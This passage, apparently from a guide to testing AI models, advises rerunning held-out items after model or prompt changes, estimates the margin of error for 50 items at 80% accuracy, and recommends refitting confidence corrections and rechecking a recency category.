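The tester should therefore rerun some held-out items in every category after a model update or a change to the prompt, the reasoning effort or the tools. With 50 items per category and 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 11 points, which is small enough to detect a change like the one in the counting example but not a shift of 5 points. If the corrected confidence no longer matches the accuracy, the tester should discard the old correction and fit a new one on answers from the new version. The tester should also recheck the recency category regularly, even when the model stays the same.
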